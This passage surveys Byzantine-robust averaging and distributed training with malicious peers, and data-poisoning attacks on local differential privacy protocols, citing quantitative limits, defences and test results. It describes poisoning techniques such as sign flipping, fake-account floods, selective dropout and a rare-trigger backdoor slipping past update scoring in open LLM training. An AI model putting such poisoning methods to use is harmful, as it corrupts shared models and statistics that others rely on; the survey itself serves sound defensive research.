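Two groups with few links between them are also easy to attack. Suppose every member of the first group holds 0, and one cheater has a link to each group. In one case, the second group also holds 0, but the cheater pretends to represent another group whose members all hold 1. In the other case, the second group holds 1, and the cheater pretends to represent a group whose members all hold 0. The first group sees the same messages in both cases, but the correct average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Any answer it settles on is therefore wrong by at least 0.25 in at least one case.

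According to He and colleagues, the risk depends on how much weight honest users give to cheating neighbours and how well the honest users are connected to each other. The number of cheaters is therefore a poor measure of the risk. He and colleagues recommend adding random links.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, turn this into a limit. Let b be the largest total weight of cheaters around any honest user, and let μ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest part of the network, a number that is small when the network is easy to cut in two. A method should at least bring honest users closer, on average, to their correct mean. No method can guarantee this on the basis of b and μ alone unless

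2b < μ.

If everyone is linked to everyone else with weight 1, μ is the number of honest users and b is the number of cheaters, so the condition requires cheaters to make up less than a third of the network. In the ring of four with D cheating, the honest users A, B and C form a line, for which μ is 1. Since b is also 1, the condition fails.

Clipping could reach this limit if each user knew which neighbours were honest when it set its threshold. The guarantee from He and colleagues also depends on this knowledge, and Gaucher and colleagues point out that the practical threshold used in He and colleagues' experiments has no theoretical support. Gaucher and colleagues' rule needs only an upper bound on the number of cheating neighbours. If all links have weight 1 and a user may have up to b cheating neighbours, the user sorts the distances to its neighbours' values and uses the 2b-th largest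 as τ. This works if 4b < μ, which allows just under a fifth of the users in a fully linked network to cheat. An earlier method by Wu and colleagues was guaranteed to be robust only if the share of cheating users was at most 1/(9√h), where h is the number of honest users, or about 1 per cent when h is 100.

Even below the limit, cheaters can add a little bias at each gossip step. By Gaucher and colleagues' formula, one cheater linked to 100 honest users, all linked to each other, can shift the final average by at most a quarter of the standard deviation of the starting values. Real attacks may shift it much less than this worst-case bound. In poorly connected networks, the bound can exceed one standard deviation. The users then still agree, but possibly on a value further from the correct average than their starting values were.

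### Why masked values defeat trimming and clipping

Both methods require honest users' numbers to be close together, but cancelling masks spread them far apart. In the earlier example with three users, the published values were 4.15, −3.62 and 1.03. Their average is 0.52, but dropping the largest and the smallest leaves 1.03, even though all three users were honest. Dropping a user's number also leaves the matching masks in other users' numbers uncancelled.

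A larger group doesn't solve this. With 10,000 users and about 40 masks each, published values have a standard deviation of about 219. Trimming the highest and lowest tenth of these values produces a typical error of about 0.54 even if nobody cheats, which is nearly as bad as the error of 0.6 from local noise.

If the group clips with a threshold of several hundred, honest masked values get through, but so does a cheater who adds several hundred. With a threshold of 1, a user who publishes 219 can move by at most 1 per step and needs more than 200 steps to get near the average. If a cheater's neighbours give it a total weight of 1, it can add 1 to the honest total at each step, or more than 200 over the same period. The bound from Gaucher and colleagues has the same problem because it grows in proportion to the spread of the starting values.

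Secure aggregation masks each user's update, so others cannot clip it directly. Instead, users prove that their update is within a size limit before they mask it. Peers training on public data don't need masks, so they can clip updates directly and check how each peer computed its update.

### Recomputing another peer's update

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, design a protocol for volunteers who pool their computers to train a large model. Every peer has the whole dataset, and fewer than half of the peers may be malicious. In each step, a peer computes a gradient, a vector that shows how to change every parameter to reduce the error on a small batch of data. A public random number determines the batch, so anyone can compute the same gradient. A step then works as follows:

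1. Each peer cuts its gradient into as many slices as there are peers. It publishes a hash of every slice, which commits it to its numbers, and sends the first slice to the first peer, the second to the second, and so on.
2. Each peer combines the slices it has received, clipping outliers. It publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
3. The peers jointly draw a random number and use it to check whether each slice was combined correctly.
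4. The same draw picks one or more validators and a peer for each of them to check. The validator recomputes that peer's gradient instead of contributing one of its own in the next step.

Splitting the gradient into parts greatly reduces communication because no peer has to receive everyone's full vector. The checks add some data, but the amount doesn't depend on the size of the model.

The clipping in the second step, called CenteredClip, looks for a centre x at which the clipped differences balance:

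Σ_i (g_i − x) · min(1, τ/‖g_i − x‖) = 0.

If three honest peers send 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a cheater sends 1,000, and τ is 1, the centre is about 0.53, while the plain average would be about 250. The honest values pull the centre down by about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23, which together balance the cheater's upward pull, limited to 1 by τ.

The check in the third step uses the same equation. Each peer multiplies its clipped difference by a random vector and publishes the result, a single number. These numbers must add up to zero. A peer that combined its slices wrongly can't adjust its answer to suit the random vector, because it has already published a hash of that answer. Accomplices could publish false numbers to make the sum zero, but validators check those numbers too.

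If a validator reports a mismatch, all peers repeat the calculation and compare it with the published hash. They ban the accused peer if the report is true and the validator if it is false. For faults that peers can't check by recomputing, such as a message that never arrived, any peer can have another removed, but only by leaving as well. The group loses at most one honest peer and at least one malicious one each time, so a malicious minority can't become a majority this way, although it can shrink the group.

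If 7 of 16 peers cheat and one randomly chosen validator checks one random peer per step, an honest validator checks any given cheater about once in 27 steps. A cheater can therefore expect to attack about 27 times before being banned, though clipping limits the damage. Spacing out the attacks doesn't lower the risk of being caught on each one.

### Tests with seven attacks

Gorbunov and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs using 16 peers, 7 of them cheaters. The cheaters behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then all attacked at every step until the group banned them.

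| Attack | What each cheater sends |
|---|---|
| Sign flipping | The opposite of its true gradient, enlarged 1,000 times |
| Random direction | A very large vector in a random direction that all cheaters share |
| Label flipping | A gradient computed with the wrong labels |
| Delayed gradient | Its true gradient from 1,000 steps earlier |
| Inner product manipulation, weaker | The honest peers' average times −0.1 |
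| Inner product manipulation, stronger | The honest peers' average times −0.6 |
| "A little is enough" | Shifted values that stay within the normal spread of honest ones |

The group usually banned all seven cheaters within 150 steps. This fits a simple calculation, which gives an average of about 37 steps. With strong clipping and one validator, the model recovered from every attack except "a little is enough". Recovering from that attack took two validators, or an eighth of the group's computing power. Weaker clipping was less effective against very large vectors. The other defences in the comparison, including medians and CenteredClip with a trusted server but no validators, failed against most of the attacks.

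Without attackers, the protocol had little effect on final accuracy, which was 0.6 per cent lower than with ordinary averaging under strong clipping and 0.1 per cent higher under weak clipping. Starting the attacks at step 10,000, or attacking only from time to time, made no significant difference.

In a second test, 16 machines trained ALBERT-large, a language model, again with seven cheaters and one validator. The attacks began at step 1,000 or step 5,000. Gorbunov and colleagues left out delayed gradients, which had done little harm, as well as inner product manipulation and "a little is enough", which are hard to carry out efficiently on separate machines. Some of the remaining attacks, such as sign flipping, raised the model's loss considerably. After the bans, the model recovered much faster than if training had restarted from scratch, and strong clipping sped up the recovery. Leaving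 out "a little is enough" matters because it had been the hardest attack to stop in the first test.

A banned cheater might come back under new names. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore suggest that newcomers compute correct gradients for many steps before their work counts, so that someone posing as ten peers has to do ten peers' worth of computation.

### Scoring an update by its effect

Recomputation works only if every peer does exactly the prescribed calculation. A peer with a faster computer might do better by processing more data, but its update would then fail the comparison. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, propose a scoring system called Gauntlet, which allows such differences. A validator applies each update to the model and measures how much it helps:

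LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D).

Here L is the model's loss on a data sample D, θ the current parameters, Δ the peer's update and β a small step size. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.485, the score is 0.015. A harmful update gets a negative score.

The scores vary a lot between rounds, and the validator has time to test only a few peers in each. It therefore ranks the peers it has tested and updates a long-term rating for each one, similar to a chess rating.

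A lazy peer could copy someone else's good update. To detect this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the data and measures how much the peer's update improves the model on that portion and on other data. A peer that has trained on its portion should usually improve the model more there. A copier's update does about equally well on both, so its running score from these comparisons tends towards zero. The validator multiplies this running score by the peer's rating.

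The validator also runs quick checks on a larger number of peers. A peer fails if its update is late, missing or in the wrong format, or if its copy of the model is out of date. Each failure multiplies the peer's running score by 0.75, so ten failures in a row reduce it to about 6 per cent of its earlier value. Peers with the best scores contribute to the average and earn the most cryptocurrency. The reward grows with the square of the score, which makes one strong peer more profitable than several weak ones and discourages people from registering many times.

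Lidin and colleagues name two gaps in the scoring. A peer may cheat in a way that doesn't affect its score, and a single bad update can get into the average before the peer's score falls. For example, a backdoor triggered by rare inputs could go unnoticed because the samples of ordinary data used for scoring would hardly ever contain them. The 2025 version reduces the second problem by rescaling all updates to the same length before averaging them. Relying on the validator is also a risk. Several validators can share the scoring, but in that version the one with the most cryptocurrency staked chose the list of contributors.

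### What Covenant-72B revealed about bad peers

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet. Anyone with enough computing power could join, and at least 70 different peers contributed. Gauntlet now gave a peer a negative score if its update improved the model more on random data than on the peer's assigned data. The system also scaled updates relative to their median length. If 17 updates all have that length, a cheater who reverses its own update shifts the average by 2/17 of that length, or about 12 per cent.

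On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates each round and Gauntlet used those from 16.9 of them, leaving out about 30 per cent. Some of these exclusions may be due to a cap of 20 contributors per round. Lidin and colleagues (2026) also mention failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying, but give no figures for each reason. The number of deliberate attackers is therefore unknown and could be zero.

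The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model that Meta trained in a data centre. Open participation evidently didn't ruin the training. But nobody tested the system with controlled attacks, as Gorbunov and colleagues did with theirs. Gauntlet's simulations covered only a peer that processed twice as much data and one that had fallen three rounds behind, and the ratings distinguished both from an ordinary peer.

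### When no peer holds the whole model

A very large model may not fit on one peer's computer, so the group can split it by layers. Each peer then receives the previous layers' output, processes it and passes the result on. Trimming and clipping updates doesn't protect these messages, because a false one goes straight into the next peer's calculation.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifiers between the layers. Each verifier keeps a running average of the messages and flags any message that differs too much from it on one of several measures, such as the share of entries with the opposite sign. The verifier bans a peer after five mild violations, or immediately after an extreme one, and removes one violation from the peer's count after 100 clean steps. It also notifies later verifiers of a flagged message, so that they don't penalise honest peers for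 errors that began earlier.

In tests with up to 176 workers, the F1 score, which is high only if a system catches most cheaters and rarely accuses honest workers, was generally above 90 per cent. Some weak attacks went undetected, but they did little damage to the model. The method assumes that fewer than half of the workers at each stage are malicious, that honest participants run the first and last layers, and that nobody cheats during a warm-up period. Under the forgiveness rule, a worker who commits one mild violation every 101 steps would never be banned, though the verifier would still flag each violation.

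*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a system for open training from the same company, relies on a central service that verifies a newcomer's software package before admitting it, and on tools that monitor each machine. The system trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributor machines. Its design mainly addresses failures and departures, of which there were 607. Checking the software at admission doesn't by itself prove that a machine's later results are correct.

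### Why recomputation fails on private data

A validator can't repeat a peer's calculation without the data that went into it. If the data are medical records, each check reveals a batch of them to another participant. In the ResNet-18 test, one validator per step would have recomputed about 25,000 batches of eight photographs, or 200,000 photographs. The dataset contains 50,000, so the validators would have seen almost all of it. Fewer checks would reveal less data, but catching cheaters would take longer.

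A validator can't check a peer's gradient against one computed from its own data. Two hospitals with different patients will compute different gradients even if both are honest, so a mismatch doesn't prove that either one cheated. For the same reason, Gorbunov and colleagues assume that all peers draw from the same dataset. They cite an earlier proof by He and colleagues that, without this assumption, no method can be made as accurate as desired when some peers are malicious.

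A validator can score an update by its effect on the model using public data, so it doesn't need the peer's private records. But it has to see the update, which can itself leak private data. The score can also make an honest peer look like a cheater. For example, a hospital that treats a rare disease may send an honest update that makes the model slightly worse on other peers' patients.

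## False reports that pass every check

None of the checks so far can detect a false input within the permitted range, such as an income of 0.3 entered as 0.9. Among 10,000 users, that lie raises the average by only 0.00006. Such lies become dangerous when one person controls many accounts, or under local differential privacy, where the server has to magnify every report to recover the average.

### What a trusted centre could notice

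A trusted centre can't rule out such lies either. Sabater and colleagues add that honest outliers are common, so the centre may be unable to tell them from false ones, and that it may also miss a small bias in an ordinary-looking number. They conclude that GOPA can offer guarantees similar to those of automated auditing of data shared with a central party.

A centre that holds the raw data can investigate reports that pass its automated checks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people falsely enter an income of exactly 1. The centre sees 100 identical entries, can compare them with those people's occupations and can ask for payslips. In GOPA, every user commits with a different random number, so 100 commitments to the same income look unrelated, and the group sees only the average, which is up to 0.01 too high.

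Zero-knowledge proofs can replace some of this checking. For example, users could prove that nobody under 16 has entered an income above 0.2. But the group has to think of such a rule in advance, whereas a centre can notice a pattern that nobody expected. The group could also compute a second private average, the share of users with incomes above 0.95. An unusually high share would suggest that some users had lied, but wouldn't show which ones. Each extra average also reduces privacy.

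Small lies are a problem for both centralised and decentralised averaging. If 1,000 out of 10,000 people each add 0.05 to their income, the average rises by 0.005, and a centre that looks through the entries would probably find nothing odd.

### Inputs signed by someone else

For critical data, Sabater and colleagues suggest certified inputs, where a third party that knows the true value, such as a tax office, signs it. The user then proves in zero knowledge that the number they committed to has a valid signature, so the group learns neither the number nor the signature.

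The signer can also be a part of the user's own device, as Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen (2024), in *Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity*, propose. One of their examples is an energy company that wants to know the average consumption of a group of households. An app adds the privacy noise, because existing smart meters can't, and the householder may have tampered with the app. The protocol therefore works as follows:

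1. The meter signs its reading.
2. The household and the company jointly produce the random numbers for the noise.
3. The app computes the noisy report and proves that it used a signed reading and the agreed random numbers.
4. The company checks the proof without seeing the reading.

Bontekoe and colleagues tested three versions on smart-meter and location data. The user's device took 0.6 to 1.8 seconds to produce a report, and the server took 5 to 7 milliseconds to check it. Each report was 200 to 485 bytes, plus a small one-time message. The slowest version also sends the reports through a trusted shuffler, which mixes them so that the server can't tell who sent which.

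It is hard to find a signer that can verify the reported value. Bontekoe and colleagues trust a phone's location because the operating system reads it before any app can change it, but this fails if the owner has modified the operating system. A signature also can't show that a measurement was fair. For example, a thermometer held over a stove will sign a genuine reading of 40 degrees. The signature must also cover the time and the device, or users could submit whichever old reading suits them. Usually nobody can sign for opinions or private habits. Li, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* that existing systems can authenticate data only from well-known sources, and that authenticating data from unidentified sources is an open problem.

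### Many accounts for one liar

The limit of 1/n applies to each account, and one person may have many. If a liar adds k accounts to n genuine ones and enters 1 in all of them, an average of x rises by

k(1 − x)/(n + k).

Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, cite an earlier study of the underground market, where a phone-verified Google account cost between $0.03 and $0.50. At these prices, an attack on 10,000 genuine users with an average of 0.5 would cost the following:

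| Fake accounts | New average | Shift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50005 | 0.00005 | up to $0.50 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.005 | $3 to $50 |
| 1,000 | 0.545 | 0.045 | $30 to $500 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | $300 to $5,000 |

At ε = 0.1, 1,000 fake accounts can shift the average by about seven times GOPA's typical error. Each account can pass every proof because its input is in range, its masks cancel and its noise is drawn fairly. The accounts also threaten privacy, and GOPA can protect against this only if the group allowed for that many colluders when it chose its settings.

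The main protection is to limit each person to one account, and it would keep expelled cheaters from returning. A tax office that certifies incomes could also enforce this limit by issuing one credential per taxpayer. However, somebody has to keep a register of participants, and people without the right documents can't take part.

### One local report can count 183 times

Under local differential privacy, a cheater needs few accounts to bias the average. For inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, each user adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 61. A report of 183 is three standard deviations above zero, and about 14 of 10,000 honest users would report at least that much. Yet one false report of 183 raises the average of 10,000 reports by 0.0183, 183 times as much as a false input of 1 would.

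A group of cheaters can be even harder to notice. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 users draw their noise honestly but drop the minus sign whenever it is negative. Their noise then averages about 49 instead of 0, which raises the overall average by about 0.49, almost half the range of the inputs. The number of users with positive noise rises from about 5,000 to 5,050, but it normally varies by about 50 by chance, so the increase is hard to notice.

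In such a small group, noise from honest users alone causes a typical error of 0.61, so the result would be of little use even without cheaters. With a million users, most of this noise averages out and the error falls to 0.06, but the bias from cheating does not average out. If 1 per cent of the users cheat in this way, they still shift the result by 0.49.

Clipping extreme reports helps little because it also weakens the signal from honest reports, so the server has to scale the clipped reports back up to get the right average. If the server clips at 61, each cheater can still count for about 89. Even if it keeps only the sign of each report, a cheater counts for about 77.

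### Why the server has to magnify reports

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) show in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that this weakness extends beyond Gaussian noise. Local privacy makes each report almost independent of the user's true value, so the server can learn from the reports only by reacting strongly to small changes in them, which cheaters can cause.

Suppose users apply randomised response, reporting their true yes-or-no answer with probability 55 per cent and the opposite answer with probability 45 per cent. If nobody's true answer is yes, 45 per cent of the reports are yes, and if everybody's is, 55 per cent are. To estimate the true share, the server scales this 10-point range up to 100 points. Now suppose that 100 users in a group of 10,000 cheat, and that half of the 9,900 honest users have yes as their true answer. On average, the estimated share of yes answers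 rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent if the cheaters falsely enter yes but randomise correctly, and to 55 per cent if they always report yes.

In general, m liars among n users can shift an average by about m/n if they can falsify only their inputs. If they can choose their reports, the shift is of the order of m/(εn). Cheu and colleagues prove that no protocol in which each user sends a single report can guarantee a smaller order of shift. For any such protocol, some attack can make one population look like another whose true average differs by about that much.

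The problem gets worse when users choose from a long list. In a survey of which of d possible words people type, the total error over all words can reach the order of m√d/(εn). Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, with 10,000 words and ε = 0.1, corrupting roughly one user in a thousand could make the result meaningless.

Equally private protocols can differ a lot in how easy they are to manipulate. In stochastic rounding, one of the two methods that Li and colleagues attack, each user sends only −1 or 1. At ε = 0.1, with inputs between 0 and 1, the server converts these to about −9.5 and 10.5, so no single report can count for more than about 10.5. With Gaussian noise, a single report can count for 183 or more.

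### Attacks with a particular aim

Cao and colleagues study attackers who want to make certain items look popular, such as a phishing page in a survey of browser homepages. In one of the protocols they attack, OUE, each user sends one bit per item. The bit for the user's own item is 1 with probability 1/2. At ε = 1, every other bit is 1 with probability 0.27. To correct for this noise, the server counts each 1 as about

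(1 − 0.27)/(0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 3.2 users.

A fake user who sets the bits of ten target items to 1 therefore counts as about 32 users. If 5 per cent of all users are fake, the estimated shares of the ten items rise by a total of 1.58, or about 16 percentage points each. This total matches the gain Cao and colleagues report for this protocol. In the related task of finding the most popular items, making 5 per cent of users fake was enough to push ten randomly chosen items into the top 15 on all three datasets tested.

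Two defences worked well against this attack on OUE. Normalisation, which forces the estimated shares to be non-negative and add up to 1, reduced the total gain from 1.58 to 0.46. Filtering out suspicious users reduced it almost to zero, because only about two honest users in a million would have all ten bits set. But attackers could make fake users harder to filter out by having each one promote only two of the ten items. The total gain would fall to about 0.32, but 7 per cent of honest users would have the same two bits set by chance. Against OLH, a more compact protocol in which users report a noisy group number instead of one bit per item, the attack still gained 0.43 with both defences in place.

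Li and colleagues consider attackers who want to move a mean and a variance to chosen values. A company might do this to mislead a rival's market research about customers' incomes. The attackers first estimate the honest users' total from earlier published statistics or from a few compromised users. They then calculate the reports their fake users must send.

In the tests, 10 per cent of the users were fake and ε was usually 1. In a dataset of San Francisco pensions, the true mean was $46,249 and the attackers aimed for $51,515. On the protocol's scale from −1 to 1, the resulting mean was within 0.03 per cent of its target and the variance was within 0.93 per cent of its target. The attack also worked with imprecise information. With New York taxi data, the attackers' estimate of the honest users' total was 18 per cent off, but they still moved the mean from −0.022 to 0.056, against a target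 of 0.06.

Stronger privacy (a smaller ε) makes this kind of precise attack harder, because noise from honest users blurs the result. Even at ε = 0.1, though, the attack on the pension data came within 2.2 per cent of the target mean and 4 per cent of the target variance. Cao and colleagues found that stronger privacy helps attackers who only want the largest possible shift, because each fake report then counts for more, so choosing ε can't solve both problems.

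As a defence, Li and colleagues have the server draw thousands of random subsets of users and calculate a mean for each. The server then sorts these means into two clusters and keeps the larger one, on the assumption that most subsets contain mainly honest users. This worked best when there were few fake users and the attacker's target was far from the true value. If the subsets were too small or too large, the estimate was worse than with no defence.

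### Proofs that leave a choice

Cheu and colleagues recommend enforcing correct randomisation. Users can prove that they drew their randomness fairly, as they can with GOPA's noise, so a cheater can no longer choose a report freely. But the cheater may still see the finished report and decide not to send it.

In the randomised response example, suppose each of the 100 cheaters enters yes but sends nothing if the report comes out as no. About 55 send a yes and 45 send nothing. The estimated share rises from 50 to about 52.8 per cent, roughly half the effect of choosing reports freely. Sun, Imola and He (2026), in *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, call this selective dropout.

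An earlier protocol, Verity, prevents selective dropout by encrypting the report so that the user can't read it before sending it. In the configuration that Sun and colleagues cite, with a yes-or-no question, the user and the server each needed more than 20 minutes. Sun and colleagues therefore ask how much harm selective dropout does. Their protocol allows it and combines a secret random number from the user with one from the server, much as GOPA does for its noise. It took less than half a second per user on average, based on computing times measured on a server and simulated network delays.

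How much the proofs help depends on the question and the type of noise. For a yes-or-no question, they reduce the damage by only a constant factor, such as the half in the example. With k categories, they reduce the worst-case damage by a factor of about √k, ignoring constants, for three of the four protocols analysed. For 10,000 categories, that is about 100. One of the three is RAPPOR, which Google has used. It sends one noisy bit per category, so a cheater who can write any report can set all the bits at once, while one who can only withhold reports has to wait for a favourable pattern to occur by chance.

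In the fourth protocol, HST, each user receives a public random string and sends back a single noisy bit. A cheater therefore has little to choose from even without proofs, so adding them makes no such difference. However, in tests with 10 per cent cheaters at ε = 1, HST's error was up to 2.7 times that of the best protocol with proofs. Its server must also do work proportional to the number of users times the number of categories.

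### Looking for false reports afterwards

An organiser that can't change the software on users' devices has to look for cheating in the reports it receives. For RAPPOR, Sun and colleagues suggest searching for pairs of reports that are too similar to have arisen independently. For a second protocol, in which each user sends a single number, they limit how often any one number can count. In tests, the remaining error was smaller than with no protection but larger than with proofs.

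Detection works well mainly against attackers who don't try to hide. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (2025) tests this for surveys that ask how many people fall within some range, such as an income bracket. The detector found the crudest attack almost every time and a second attack in 40 to 50 per cent of cases. It flagged an adaptive version of the second attack about as often as it flagged honest data, so an alarm was not evidence of that attack. A stricter setting would also flag more honest users.

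Correcting the estimate can also make it less accurate. The same study applied LDPRecover, which corrects estimated shares without identifying fake users, to a range-query protocol called AHEAD. On three datasets, the correction added so much random error that AHEAD became unusable even when nobody attacked. It did less harm on a fourth dataset, where values were spread more evenly.

The method in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) first tries to filter out fake users and, where that fails, tries to recognise the type of attack and correct the estimate. But according to *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), several earlier detection methods depend on knowing the attacker's strategy, and existing correction methods lack rigorous guarantees, so a carefully designed attack may get around them. The 2026 paper's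 own method compresses each user's data with a random projection and clips the result, which gives an upper bound on the error for any attack without having to identify the attackers.

Some defences compare two reports about the same fact. In a survey of friendships, both friends can report the link between them, so a false report may contradict an honest one. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) points out that this doesn't help with newer protocols for counting groups of three mutual friends, which collect each link from only one of the two people to avoid duplicate reports. As a result, two existing defences don't work on these protocols.

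### A proved limit on privacy, robustness and accuracy

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, prove that some of this damage is unavoidable. In their setting, n participants each hold m data points, and each data point consists of d numbers. Up to f of the participants cheat, and G measures how much the honest participants' data differ. Apart from constants and logarithms, the squared error of the average is at least

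d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G².

The first term is the error that privacy adds when nobody cheats. The third is the error that cheaters add when there is no privacy, which exists because a cheater can imitate an honest participant with unusual data. The middle term is the extra error from having both privacy and cheaters, and it is f/d times the first term. With 100 cheaters, it is 100 times the first term for a single number and a ten-thousandth of it for a model with a million parameters.

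The proof of the middle term starts with one participant's real data and adds invented participants, f of whom hold only −1 while the rest hold only +1. Any group of n − f participants could be the honest ones, so the method's answer has to be accurate for every such group. Allouah and colleagues show that a very accurate answer would reveal the real participant's average more precisely than differential privacy allows.

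The result assumes that the server is honest-but-curious, fewer than half of the participants cheat, and ε is at most about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Most importantly, it assumes that each participant's messages to the server are differentially private on their own and that participants can't communicate directly with each other. If the server is trusted with the raw data, the conflict disappears, and earlier work found that privacy and robustness can even support each other.

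Cryptographic proofs avoid the middle term by changing these assumptions. Allouah and colleagues cite a proof that local privacy and robustness no longer conflict if cheaters can falsify only their data and have to randomise correctly. Proofs of correct noise enforce exactly this, provided that cheaters can't withhold reports they dislike. GOPA also breaks the assumption about messages, because a user's published number is private only thanks to masks shared with other honest users. The following estimates are for 10,000 users, 100 of whom cheat together, with ε = 0.1 and inputs between 0 and 1:

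| Method | Typical error from honest noise | Shift by the 100 cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| Local Gaussian noise without proofs | 0.61 | 0.49 if they drop minus signs; more if they take larger risks |
| Local noise with proofs, but users can withhold reports | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Local noise with proofs and no withholding | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GOPA with proofs and full repair after dropouts | 0.006 | 0.01 |

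The remaining 0.01 comes from false inputs and corresponds to the third term in the formula. Proofs about the calculation can't remove this term, and only certified inputs can reduce it.

### Shared masks without proofs

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) proposes CafCor, a method for training large models, where GOPA's proofs would take too long. CafCor uses the same two kinds of noise as GOPA, but each pair of participants generates its masks from a shared secret seed. The server then filters the masked updates by finding the direction in which they vary most and giving less weight to those furthest out in that direction. It repeats this until it has removed enough weight.

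This filter can succeed where ordinary trimming fails because an update contains many numbers, and honest noise spreads about equally in all directions while a coordinated attack tends to push in one. According to the analysis, using a trimmed average instead would make the guaranteed error bound about n times as large.

For large models, the squared error is of the order of (f + 1)d/(n²ε²), not counting the effect of differences in the participants' data. With 100 participants, five of whom cheat, this is about six times the error with a trusted server but only 6 per cent of the error with local privacy. For a single number such as an average income, another term in the bound, f/(nε²), dominates, and the guarantee is no better than with local privacy.

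In tests with 100 participants, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 72 per cent on pictures of clothing, matching private training with a trusted server and no attackers. Training with local privacy barely exceeded 30 per cent. When the malicious participants also revealed their seeds to the server, which forces the honest participants to add more noise, accuracy on the digits fell by 8 per cent.

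These results required very weak privacy, with ε between 26.4 and 39.6. At 26.4, the factor e^ε in the definition of differential privacy is about 300 billion, compared with 1.105 at ε = 0.1. The tests therefore show that the filter can handle masked updates, but not that it would work with strong privacy in a group of 100. Allouah and colleagues (2025) also leave open whether any method based on shared seeds could have a smaller error than CafCor.
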